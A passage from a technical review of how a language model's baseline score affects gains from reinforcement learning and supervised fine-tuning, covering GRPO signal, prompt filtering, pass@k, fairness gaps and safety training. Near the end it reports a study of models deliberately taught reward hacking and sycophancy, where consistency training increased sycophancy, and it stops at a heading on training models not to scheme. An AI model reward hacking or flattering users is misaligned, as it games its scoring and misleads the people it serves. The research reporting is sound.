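These formulas help interpret the gains of 15, 20 and 4 points in the three groups of prompts that started at 10%, 50% and 90%. An equal shift in log-odds would have produced gains of 10.6, 20 and 5.5 points. If GRPO instead trained each prompt with large groups of sampled answers and no influence from other prompts, the log-odds x would rise at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so sinh(x/2) would rise at a constant rate. The same training would then take 10% to 16.6%, 50% to 70% and 90% to 93.5%, for gains of 6.6, 20 and 3.5 points.

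The weak signal near the ceiling can therefore explain why the top group gained so little. The bottom group's 15-point gain is harder to explain, because GRPO's direct signal is weak there too. Regression to the mean and learning from other prompts could each account for some of the difference.

### Filtering prompts by pass rate

DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which discards every group of answers that is all correct or all wrong, because these groups produce no gradient. It keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. In its experiment, this reached the same performance as training without it, in fewer steps.

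Dynamic sampling takes more computation per step, however. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) generated up to 3 to 9 times as many samples per batch. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) measured over 25% more computation time per step, and after about step 75 its model improved less with dynamic sampling than without it.

Dynamic sampling also does little for the hardest prompts. As *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out, every prompt still gets the same number of rollouts, so the algorithm discards most groups from prompts with very low pass rates, and training concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty. The paper proposes giving harder prompts more rollouts instead. Bay and Yearick's calculations suggest that, to get 95% of the update that a very large group would give, a prompt with a 50% pass rate needs 11 rollouts and one with a 5% pass rate needs 69.

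*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a different objection, which is that filtering on hard prompts increases the average size of the advantage far more for incorrect responses than for correct ones. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid its observed mistakes without strengthening the rare successes. This conclusion seems overstated, because advantages add up to zero within every mixed group, with or without filtering, so the total weight on correct responses equals the total weight on incorrect ones. The average for incorrect responses was low before filtering only because it included so many from groups where every response was incorrect and therefore had zero advantage.

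Developers can also filter prompts before training starts. For the first stage of reinforcement learning, Washbourne and colleagues kept only prompts with an earlier pass rate of at most 75%, and most had much lower rates. The second stage used 400 kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty. For each kind, Washbourne and colleagues searched for the difficulty at which the model succeeded about half the time. The program then made the puzzles harder when the model solved more than 70% of a group and easier when it solved none.

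It's unclear how much this selection achieves. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* reports that Liang and colleagues, who trained the Qwen and Llama models compared earlier, found no selection method that reliably beat choosing prompts at random. The paper suggests this is because a problem's pass rate reveals little about how much the model will improve on it.

### Improvement without a signal

A silent group contributes nothing to the update, but the model's success on that prompt can still change, because all prompts share the same parameters. If training on prompt A moves the parameters by a small vector Δ, the log-probability of a response to prompt B changes by approximately Δ · ∇log π(response | B), where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. Even if the model never solved B during training, a correct response to B becomes more probable if Δ and this gradient point in similar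 directions, and less probable if they point in opposite directions.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* measures gains that come entirely from such transfer, because it removed problems that matched the public training sets it checked. It compared eighteen trained versions of two small models, eight of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Different research groups had trained most of them with reinforcement learning. All ten Qwen2.5-Math versions, even one trained on a single example, improved on the 249 rarely solved problems in the main analysis, with average gains of 1.5 to 7.6 points.

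Different training runs tended to improve performance on the same problems. To measure this, the study split each model's independent runs into halves, compared the halves' average gains on each problem, and estimated the highest correlation with the measured gains that any predictor could be expected to reach. This limit was 0.89 for the first model and 0.90 for the second.

Among the rarely solved problems, baseline performance correlated only weakly with gain, with a rank correlation of 0.19 for the first model and 0.29 for the second. The best predictors available before training, including combinations, captured only 30% of the predictable variation for the first model and 24% for the second.

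For the first model, the study also examined easier problems:

| Baseline | Problems | Correlation with gain | Correlation with final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 156 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 10% to 50% | 192 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Above 50% | 543 | −0.79 | 0.90 |

The strong negative correlation above 50% is largely what a ceiling would produce, as it did for the simulated stroke patients. The last column shows why a researcher shouldn't judge a predictor by final scores alone, since the baseline predicts the model's final score on a problem much better than it predicts the change in score.

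Gains on the same problem also depended on the model. On 152 problems that both base models solved in up to half of their rollouts, the correlation between the two models' gains was only 0.25.

The gains of another trained version of the same base model predicted a new run's gains better than all the other predictors combined. The correlation was 0.52 for the first model and 0.34 for the second, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the other predictors. Some of this agreement came from subtracting the same noisy baseline from both runs. With separate baselines, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still above the 0.28 and 0.16 for the best signal from the base model.

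### Starting close to zero

The formula for mixed groups suggests that models should learn little when they almost never succeed. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested this indirectly with Rubik's Cubes in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. For each of two cube sizes, they trained 41 small models that differed only in how much training they had in predicting the effects of moves. All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning on solutions, followed by the same reinforcement learning with 8 rollouts per cube.

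On the 2×2×2 cube, a model that started at 0.01% did not improve. Models that started at 2.0% gained less than 2 points, one that started at 4.6% gained 10.9 points, and the strongest rose from 12.9% to 37.7%. Among the models that started between 0% and 2%, the correlation between baseline and gain was +0.97. Gains in log-odds also grew with the baseline, from about 0.6 at 2.0% to 1.4 at 12.9%, so the bounded scale cannot explain the pattern.

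On the 3×3×3 cube, even the weakest models started between 12% and 24%, and among these the correlation between starting score and gain was −0.91. A model that started at 12.1% gained 6.4 points, while one that started at 24.0% gained 4.6. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to headroom, but the second model had only about 14% less headroom than the first and gained 28% less. Headroom alone also can't explain why gains rose again among stronger models, such as the one that started at 38.3% and gained 6.1 points.

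Each of the two correlations comes from about seven models, and the two involve different puzzles and model sizes, so they don't show that gains generally rise with the baseline up to some point and then fall. The evidence for a floor near zero is more convincing, because a floor fits both the mechanism and Qu's experiment, in which a model that never solved a mixed sequence stayed at 0%.

Within a single model, though, the hardest items can gain enormously. Gupta and colleagues measured one of their 2×2×2 models separately on cubes that needed different numbers of moves:

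| Moves needed | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.4% | 94.7% | −2.6 |
| 6 | 85.6% | 89.2% | +3.7 |
| 7 | 61.2% | 77.2% | +16.0 |
| 8 | 35.1% | 67.3% | +32.2 |
| 9 | 15.8% | 63.8% | +48.0 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 48.5% | +46.7 |

At a pass rate of 1.8%, only about 14% of groups of 8 would be mixed at first. Yet these cubes gained almost as many points as any others, and by far the most in log-odds. A likely reason is transfer: one good move turns a ten-move cube into a nine-move cube, so what the model learns about easier cubes helps it finish harder ones.

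A low average score therefore doesn't show whether a model has skills that training can build on. The model that averaged 0.01% had none, while the model given the ten-move cubes could already solve many similar cubes.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, varied the starting point by saving copies of a one-billion-parameter language model while pre-training it on 50 billion tokens. They then gave each copy the same kind of reinforcement learning. The copy saved after 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before reinforcement learning and about 18% afterwards.

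That figure leaves out failed runs. For some copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens, training succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others. Some of the 16 points also come from the copies adapting to the test's format. The untrained copies needed eight worked examples in the prompt because they could not reliably follow instructions, whereas training directly rewarded correct formatting.

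On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, Bansal and colleagues compared two ways of strengthening the starting model. A model four times as large started with a higher score but did not gain more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pre-training increased the gain substantially. The gain therefore depended on how the model had reached its baseline, and a higher baseline alone did not increase it.

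### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves how much the starting model can matter in a simplified setting. The model writes a response of N tokens, choosing each from k possibilities. Each prompt has exactly one correct response. Training adjusts only the final layer, and some choice of that layer's weights separates the right token from the wrong ones by a margin γ at every step.

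Suppose that the starting model gives the correct response to a prompt with probability α. Reinforcement learning can then raise this to 1 − ε with a number of checked responses that grows roughly as

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ².

The 1/α term is the average number of attempts a model needs to find its first success when each attempt succeeds with probability α. That is 100 attempts at a 1% success rate and a million at 0.0001%. A model that guesses every token at random, with k possible tokens at each of N steps, has α = k^(−N). With 10 possible tokens and 20 steps, it would need about 10²⁰ attempts.

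To bring the average error over all prompts below ε, training must succeed on most of the prompts where the model starts out worst. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile, Q(ε), as the starting probability of a correct response that separates the worst fraction ε of prompts from the rest. For example, if the model's probability of a correct response is at most one in a million on 5% of prompts, then Q(0.05) is about one in a million. The number of checked responses that training needs grows as 1/Q(ε). In the worst case, this requirement applies to any method that uses only rewards for final answers, and no supervised pre-training method can avoid it in general without enough examples to reach a low error on its own.

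With feedback on each step, the model can search for one correct token at a time, because a checker confirms each token as the model writes it. The number of checks needed then depends on N × k instead of growing exponentially as k^N, which in the example means 200 checks instead of 10²⁰.

These are worst-case results, so reinforcement learning may still improve a real language model on some prompts with a tiny pass rate. Real problems usually have many acceptable solutions, and training changes all the model's layers, which may create more transfer between prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu do report a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B, however. Post-training raised its likelihood quantile on 500 mathematics problems for larger values of ε, but the estimate for the very worst problems was zero both before and after. Because the estimate came from a limited number of samples, zero could mean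 either that the model can't solve those problems or that it solves them very rarely.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a prompt with pass rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts (recounted in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026). This suggests that training mainly concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already find, which researchers call sharpening.

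For example, Plyusov and colleagues found that GRPO with groups of 8 raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@1 on six mathematics tests from 10.9% to 37.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 70.5% to 64.1%.

Part of the loss may come from group size. Suppose a model solves a prompt half the time, and one unusual method accounts for 5 of those 50 percentage points. The probability that a group contains both correct and incorrect answers but no example of the unusual method is 45% with 2 rollouts, 66% with 8 and 19% with 32. Training on such a group reinforces the common methods, which can take probability away from the unusual one. Very small groups avoid much of this because they often give no signal, and large groups because they usually include the unusual method.

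Measured pass@256 followed this shape, at 75.0% after training with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32. F-GRPO with groups of 8 reached 70.3%, and its pass@1 of 38.6% was slightly higher than ordinary GRPO's. However, pass@k also fell during training in an experiment on mazes with only one correct path each, so a loss of alternative solutions can't be the only cause. Training must also make the model worse at some prompts as it gets better at others.

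*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats training as shifting probability between strategies that many prompts share. It proves, under certain assumptions, that once the strategies are specialised enough, every update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on some prompt. If the success rate falls on the hardest prompts, the base model has a higher pass@k than the trained one at large k.

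In other experiments, training expanded what a model could solve. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to their pre-trained copies raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When they applied supervised fine-tuning first, the fine-tuning raised pass@32 and reinforcement learning then slightly lowered it. They suspect that the model had less left to discover because it had already learned from correct solutions to the same questions. If they are right, sharpening results partly from the usual practice of doing supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

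*Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence for expansion. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's average pass@32 on three mathematics competitions from 70.3% to 78.3%, but with 16 rollouts per prompt instead of 8, the average reached only 71.9%. The competitions also contain just 100 problems in total. On the easiest competition, pass@32 fell from 97.5% to 95.0%, a difference of one problem.

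These results are compatible because training can cause both sharpening and expansion. Sharpening seems more likely when the model has already learned from solutions to the same problems, or when groups are large enough to contain both correct and incorrect answers but too small to include rare solutions. Expansion is more likely when the model has the necessary skills but has rarely combined them, as in the controlled experiments where reinforcement learning helped at the "edge of competence".

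The two sides also measure different kinds of headroom. If training raises a prompt's pass rate from 10% to 90%, pass@1 rises by 80 points, but pass@256 barely changes because it was already almost 100%. If training raises a pass rate from 0.1% to 1%, pass@1 rises by only 0.9 points, while pass@256 rises from 23% to 92%. Pass@256 is therefore near its ceiling on all but the hardest prompts, where progress barely changes pass@1.

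The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a model's success rate per attempt is 30% on half of a test's prompts and 2% on the other half, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 30%, so the model is better for a user who gets one answer per question. But pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%, which makes the model worse for a researcher who can check hundreds of attempts.

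Counting the individual problems that a model gains or loses avoids some of this confusion. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) draws 256 samples per problem before and after training and calls a problem newly solved if only the trained model ever succeeds, and forgotten if only the base model does. But these labels are noisy for problems with pass rates near zero. A problem with a 0.2% pass rate has a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 samples, so even if training has no effect, the problem will appear newly solved 24% of the time and forgotten another 24%. Comparing two sets of samples from the base model would show how many such changes happen by chance.

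## Supervised fine-tuning across models, tasks and groups of users

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can train a model on prompts it never solves because the training data supplies the correct response, whereas reinforcement learning has no correct response to reinforce. Some weak models gain forty points from SFT and others gain five, although in principle it should help most where a model starts lowest. The gains differ partly because a low score can mean either that a model lacks an ability or that it doesn't answer in the required form.

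### Why the signal fades as the model improves

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token in the example response has probability p, the SFT penalty for that token is −ln p, and the slope of the penalty with respect to the token's score is p − 1. Training therefore pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a token at 1% probability and 0.01 for a token at 99%.

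In the simplest case, the model chooses between two tokens and every example is correct. The log-odds x of the right token then rise at a rate proportional to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, so x + eˣ rises at a constant rate. The table compares this case with the two earlier calculations for prompts that start at 10%, 50% and 90%. In each column, there is enough training to raise the middle group from 50% to 70%.

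| Baseline | Equal shift in log-odds | GRPO with large groups | SFT on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +10.6 | +6.6 | +27.6 |
| 50% | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| 90% | +5.5 | +3.5 | +1.7 |

SFT favours the weakest prompts far more than the other two do. But the calculation covers only prompts in the training data, and a model can memorise those without getting better at new ones.

In a long response, a few surprising tokens account for most of the penalty. Suppose a model gives 95 of a response's 100 tokens a probability of 99% and the other five a probability of 20%. Those five tokens account for 89% of the penalty. If these tokens set the format, such as the label that opens the answer, the model learns the format first and may need few examples to do so.

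Mistakes in the examples lower the log-odds of the right answer. If the example answers are right with probability d, the average push on the log-odds is d(1 − p) − (1 − d)p, which simplifies to d − p. Data that is right 80% of the time therefore improves a model that is right 60% of the time but worsens one that is right 95% of the time. A model that always gives its most probable answer can still be right after training on random mistakes, because the right answer remains the most probable. Mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage, since the model learns the pattern.

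### Learning to give an answer

In the security-flaw experiment by Zibaeirad and Vieira, Qwen3-4B improved mainly because it declined to give a verdict less often. It gained between 27.5 and 41.5 points, depending on which of the five datasets it was trained on and whether it was tested on Linux code from before 2025 or from 2025 onward. On the older code, the share of questions it answered rose from 36.9% to more than 91% with four of the datasets and to 80.3% with the fifth.

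Dividing the score by the share of questions answered gives the accuracy of the verdicts. This was about 39% before fine-tuning and between 50% and 52% afterwards, about what random guessing would achieve.

Llama3.1-8B already answered every question, so it could not improve by answering more. Four of its fine-tuned versions finished 0.9 to 5.7 points lower. The fifth, trained on the Devign dataset, almost stopped giving verdicts and answered 4.1% of the questions about older code. Training on the same dataset raised the share of questions Qwen answered to 93.8%.

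Like Llama, the untrained DeepSeek-R1 started at about the level of random guessing. It scored 49.9% by calling nearly every sample vulnerable. Its fine-tuned versions scored between 23.6% and 48.5%. However, Zibaeirad and Vieira list the untrained model with 7 billion parameters and the fine-tuned ones with 32 billion, so some of the apparent loss may come from comparing different models. The same may be true of the gains of 9 to 26 points that they report for DeepSeek-R1 at naming the broad family of a flaw.

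Fine-tuning did teach some specific knowledge. After training on a dataset that labels five types of flaw, models named the exact type much more often in samples with those flaws. Two of the models each gained 33.3 percentage points, but this is only five more correct answers out of 15 samples. On other types of flaw, the same models stayed level or got slightly worse.

A model may also answer every question without having learned the researchers' criteria. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Codebook-Guided Coding of Students' Mathematics Metaphor Responses*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained two models to rate comparisons such as "if math were a food, it would be…" from very negative to very positive. On the food comparisons, agreement with human experts rose from 20.7% to 77.8% for Mistral 7B and from 36.9% to 78.7% for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which narrowed the gap between them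 from 16 points to one.

The low baselines probably came from not knowing how the experts used the codes, rather than from misunderstanding the students. The untrained Mistral, asked to label the themes of each comparison, gave the code for "difficult" to about 83% of them. Once both models had learned how the experts used the codes, the initial difference in agreement on food disappeared.

*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) comes closer to separating a model's skill at a task from its ability to answer in the required format. It used Banking77, a test in which a model matches a bank customer's message to one of 77 purposes. The study compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options, so the model could not lose points by failing to choose one. Qwen3-0.6B started at 22.2% and gained 37 to 42 points with three different training mixtures, while Qwen3.5-4B started at 69.0%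 and gained 5 to 8 points. Before training, the smaller model scored nearly the same (21.9%) when it wrote out its answers as ordinary text, so an inability to produce a valid answer does not explain its low start.

The smaller model closed 48% to 54% of its headroom and the larger one 16% to 25%, so the smaller one gained more on the other scales too. Faulty labels might make the highest achievable score lower than 100%. But even if it were 86.0%, which is what the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored, the smaller model would still have closed a larger share of its headroom.

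This advantage did not extend to skills that the training data didn't cover. Training only on messages and their purposes lowered scores on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, by 4.0 points for the larger model and 1.6 for the smaller. When Li and Wagle added reasoning questions to the training data, both models' MMLU scores rose by about a point or less.

### Faster programs from a weak start

Code optimisation offers two ways to measure the effect of the same training. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization*, asked models to speed up slow C programs in ways a compiler would miss. They call an attempt faithful if the new program works correctly and contains the intended change. A program checks for the change by examining the structure of the code.

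| Model | Faithful attempts, before and after | Speed-up, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 29% → 96% | 2.3× → 18.0× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 68% → 95% | 9.7× → 15.7× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 32B | 65% → 89% | essentially unchanged |

The smallest model started well behind the larger Qwen model and finished ahead of it on both measures. Its lead is one point in faithfulness, which could be noise, but larger in speed. Changing the scale could not remove this kind of crossover.

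Lu and colleagues think DeepSeek's programs did not get faster after fine-tuning because they were already about as fast as they could be. But the paper calculates faithfulness over all attempts and averages speed-up only over working programs, so there is another possible explanation. Fine-tuning may have mainly turned broken programs into working ones with about the same speed-up as the rest, which would raise faithfulness and leave the average speed-up about the same.

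The 96% probably also overstates how well the small model would handle an unfamiliar program. The test programs were new, but the training data could include other variants of the same patterns. In a separate comparison of 22 models, none exceeded 70% faithfulness on the benchmark, even when the prompt named the exact change to make.

### When the weakest models gain least

Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, found the opposite relationship between starting score and gain. He fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice questions about tasks such as counting letters and extracting email addresses, and tested them on 108 held-out questions.

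| Model | Before | After | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 25.9% | 31.5% | 7% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 35.2% | 45.4% | 16% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 46.3% | 72.2% | 48% |
| Qwen Coder 3B | 65.7% | 92.6% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.4% | 89.8% | 66% |

Differences in answer format can explain little of these results, because every model already gave a validly formatted answer at least 92% of the time on the full set of questions. Random guessing would score about 33%, because the questions had two, three or four options. The smallest model therefore went from somewhat below chance to roughly chance, a gain of six correct answers. It had plenty of room to improve but apparently too little capacity to learn the tasks.

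Some of the stronger models' gains may come from repetition among the questions. The 1,085 questions have only 158 distinct stems, so many test questions probably resembled training questions closely. The results also list only models that improved, so the pattern could look different if fine-tuning made any others worse.

These results are compatible with Li and Wagle's, because a low score makes the training signal strong, but whether the model generalises from it to new questions depends on what the model already represents. A model with 135 million parameters may represent very little of use. Each study compares only a handful of models that also differ in size and pre-training, so neither can isolate the effect of the baseline.

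### Training on facts the model does not know

How well a model already knows each training example also matters. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete facts about places, using many phrasings of each fact and drawing ten answers to each prompt. They grouped the facts by the share of answers that were correct. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama-3-8B on 1,920 facts from one group at a time and tested them on other facts.

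| Facts used for training | Accuracy on half-known test facts | Accuracy on well-known test facts | Average over five levels of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (never completed correctly) | 55.0% | 83.5% | 45.5% |
| Half-known (over 25%, up to 50%) | 75.6% | 90.7% | 57.5% |
| Well known (over 75%) | 68.3% | 93.2% | 53.9% |

Training on unknown facts did the most damage, which fits how SFT works. The model assigns these answers a low probability, so each example changes its parameters a lot. These large changes can disrupt its existing knowledge, and learning where one obscure village is does not help the model locate another. None of the copies answered more than 2% of the unknown test facts correctly.

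Training on more data often lowered performance, which peaked at 240 examples for every group of facts. With unknown facts, accuracy was about 9 points lower after 1,920 examples than after 240. Presumably, a few hundred examples were enough to teach the model how to answer such questions, and the rest mostly altered its knowledge. In support of this, Ye and colleagues could undo up to 90% of the parameter changes without harming performance, and doing so sometimes improved it by more than 10 points. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, so the best number of examples may differ for newer ones.

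### A direct test with satellite images

Ailuro and colleagues directly tested whether the effect of training depends on the baseline, although mainly with reinforcement learning. The correlation between baseline and the share of headroom closed was −0.71 across kinds of task (p = 0.088) and −0.56 across 12 individual benchmarks (p = 0.059). Neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level.

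Random variation between training runs is unlikely to have produced the pattern. A second run with another seed gave almost the same gains, with a rank correlation of 0.965. The two runs' scores differed by an average of 1.4 points, compared with an average gain of 10. Both runs share a starting model and baseline scores, so their agreement cannot rule out errors in the baselines. Those errors should be small compared with the spread of the scores, which ran from about 5 to 88.

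The scale is not a convincing explanation either, because an equal shift in log-odds would make this correlation positive. But the benchmarks use different kinds of score. The highest baseline, 88 for captioning, measures similarity to a reference text, so it doesn't mean that 88% of the captions were right.

The effects of the baseline and the variety of training data are still hard to separate. In a regression that included both, the effect of the baseline had a p-value of 0.065. Leaving out the object-detection benchmarks, which had the lowest baselines, strengthened the effect (p = 0.003), so those benchmarks did not create it. But these p-values treat the seven kinds of task as the independent units, which is a small number for this type of calculation.

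A smaller experiment compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same data, using a model with 2 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning scored higher on 8 of 12 benchmarks. On one detection benchmark, the model scored 0 before training, 6.8 after SFT and 3.3 after reinforcement learning. On a benchmark for outlining objects, it scored 0.4 before training, 30.3 after SFT and 60.5 after reinforcement learning. SFT therefore does not always do better when the starting score is near zero. The reward gave partial credit for overlapping the right area, so reinforcement learning could make progress before the model had fully solved anything.

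### Longer pre-training can make fine-tuning harder

A model that starts out better than another can even end up worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B from different points in its pre-training to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on tests of reasoning and knowledge, roughly level with a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion.

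Headroom cannot explain this result, because the copy with the higher baseline ended with the lower score. Springer and colleagues argue that longer pre-training makes a model more fragile. They added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of much smaller models and measured how much worse the models then predicted text. The damage grew steadily with the amount of pre-training. Early in pre-training, the model improves faster than its fragility grows, so extra pre-training still improves its predictions after the noise is added. Later, the fragility grows faster, and extra pre-training makes those predictions worse.

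Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, put more of the blame on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pre-training. A one-parameter example shows why this might matter:

1. Suppose that the loss is ½hx², where h measures how sharply it curves.
2. One step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x.
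3. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and x grows without limit.

A high learning rate therefore keeps a model out of sharply curved regions, and lowering the rate lets it enter them, where a small change to the parameters does more harm. SmolLM3-3B's developers held the learning rate constant for most of pre-training, and the damage from fine-tuning jumped just when they began to lower it.

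Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The small models in the earlier experiments all finished with a learning rate of zero, and those pre-trained for longer were still more fragile. But a longer schedule also has more steps at low learning rates, so those experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

The effect's practical importance for large models is uncertain. Springer and colleagues did not find it in OLMo-7B pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and most of the later experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The fine-tuning method also matters. Smaller steps preserve more of the original model's abilities, but Springer and colleagues warn that they can also limit what it learns. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) moved gradually from pre-training data to instruction data. Its best result on one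 instruction dataset came from the copy of the model with the most pre-training.

### Gaps between groups of users

Developers often want to know whether training makes a model fairer to speakers of different languages or dialects, or to different demographic groups. The answer can depend on the measure even when the scores are exact. Suppose training raises a model's success rate from 95% to 98% for group A and from 80% to 88% for group B.

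| Measure of the gap | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 15 points | 10 points | Narrower |
| Success rate of A divided by that of B | 1.19 | 1.11 | Narrower |
| Error rate of B divided by that of A | 4 | 6 | Wider |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.56 | 1.90 | Wider |

Training prevents 80 failures per thousand requests from group B and 30 per thousand from group A. However, requests from group B were four times as likely to fail as those from group A before training, and are six times as likely afterwards.

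If training removes the same share of every group's errors, the gap in points shrinks by that share and the ratio of error rates stays the same. We should therefore expect the gap in points to narrow when training works equally well for everyone by this measure. In the example, training removed 60% of group A's errors and 40% of group B's. Group B would have had to reach 92% to keep the ratio at 4.

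The ratio of error rates can exaggerate small differences near the ceiling. If one group succeeds 99.9% of the time and another 99.5%, the second has five times the error rate, but the difference is four failures in a thousand. Few people would care about that difference if the mistake were harmless, but they might if it were a wrong dose of medicine.

A study may also find a significant change on only one of the two measures. With 1,000 independent questions per group before training and another 1,000 afterwards, the five-point narrowing in the example is 2.7 times its standard error. The rise in the error ratio is only about 1.4 times its standard error on a logarithmic scale, because group A has just 20 failures after training. A researcher who reported only the significant result would conclude that the gap had narrowed.

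Zhang and colleagues' study measured gaps between two kinds of comparison rather than between groups of users, but it shows that the same training data can affect a gap differently in two models. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B started 4.4 points better on food comparisons than on animal ones and finished 10.2 points better. The ratio of its animal error rate to its food error rate also rose, from 1.07 to 1.48. Mistral 7B started 6.0 points worse on food and finished 1.2 points better, so its gap changed direction and became smaller on both measures.

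These changes are uncertain because there were fewer than 200 test responses of each kind. If the results before and after training were independent, the 5.8-point widening of the gap for DeepSeek would have a standard error of about 7 points. The true standard error is probably smaller because both tests used the same responses, but the evidence for a wider gap is still weak.

Pooled results for several dialects can hide such changes. *DialectLLM* (2026) fine-tuned two models on conversations in varieties of English, which raised accuracy on the first turn of a conversation from 30% to about 90%. An average like this could come from one dialect rising from 50% to 98% and another from 10% to 82%. The gap between them would then fall from 40 points to 16, while the ratio of their error rates would rise from 1.8 to 9. The same average could also come from both dialects rising from 30% to 90%,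 with no gap before or after training.

The improvement needed little data. On one task, Qwen3-8B reached 47% with 1.2% of the training examples and 93% with 10%. The researchers kept the words used to generate the test conversations out of the training data, so the model could not have memorised those words from it. But the same system generated the training and test data, so the model may partly have learned how that system writes dialect, which may not match how people speak.

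Fine-tuning on a language's dominant variety may do little for speakers of its other varieties. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) tested eight French-language models on idioms from Québec. Four scored below random guessing on at least one test, and none was among the best models. Most had learned from text written in France or machine-translated into standard French. The paper compares finished models, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning widened the gap or the original models were already weak on Québec idioms.

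*DiaLLM* (2026) assumes that post-training cannot supply knowledge of a dialect that the model lacks, so it continues pre-training on dialect text before fine-tuning. One version is fine-tuned on general instructions and another on responses written with features of a single dialect. If the assumption is right, SFT should narrow a gap mainly when the model already knows the dialect but does not use that knowledge. Ye and colleagues' results with unknown facts also suggest this, although a dialect, unlike a list of unrelated places, has regular patterns that a model can generalise.

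*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) has a design that would also suit fine-tuning. It pairs each test in Québec French with a standard French test of the same skill and compares every adapted model with its own baseline. Each pair therefore gives the four scores needed to measure a change in the gap between the two varieties of French, two from before training and two from after.

Even with such pairs, one test may be harder than the other. Suppose a model starts at 90% on the standard test and 50% on the Québec one, and training raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on both. The scores become 96.1% and 73.1%. The gap falls from 40 points to 23 and the ratio of error rates rises from 5 to 6.8, although training shifted the underlying ability by the same amount in both varieties.

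## Safety training and the starting rate of bad behaviour

A model that gives harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests can improve by at most 2 percentage points, but it can get worse by up to 98. Training may therefore show almost no benefit on a model that starts safe, but large harm if something goes wrong.

The percentage scale alone produces some of this asymmetry. Suppose a training run is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of bad behaviour by 1. From a start of 50%, the rate moves to 73% or 27%, a change of 23 points either way. From a start of 2%, it moves to 5.3% or 0.7%, a rise of 3.3 points or a fall of only 1.3. Averaged over many runs starting from 2%, the rate would therefore rise by about one point.

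Sampling error also makes improvement hard to detect in a model that is already safe. On a test of 200 prompts, a 2% rate of bad behaviour means about four failures. Even if training removes all four, the improvement is not statistically significant, because a paired comparison needs at least six prompts on which the models before and after training differ. A rise to 10%, or about 20 failures, would be hard to miss, so such a test mainly detects damage.

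The same training can also improve one behaviour and worsen another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately taught models to misbehave, then used seven methods to train them to give consistent answers when a prompt was repeated or rephrased. Two methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs, but all seven increased sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer) more often than they reduced it. Africa and Mani left out models that had not learned to misbehave, so a lack of room to improve cannot explain the difference. They suggest that consistency training suppresses bad behaviour that varies with the phrasing and entrenches behaviour that is already stable.

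### Training models not to scheme

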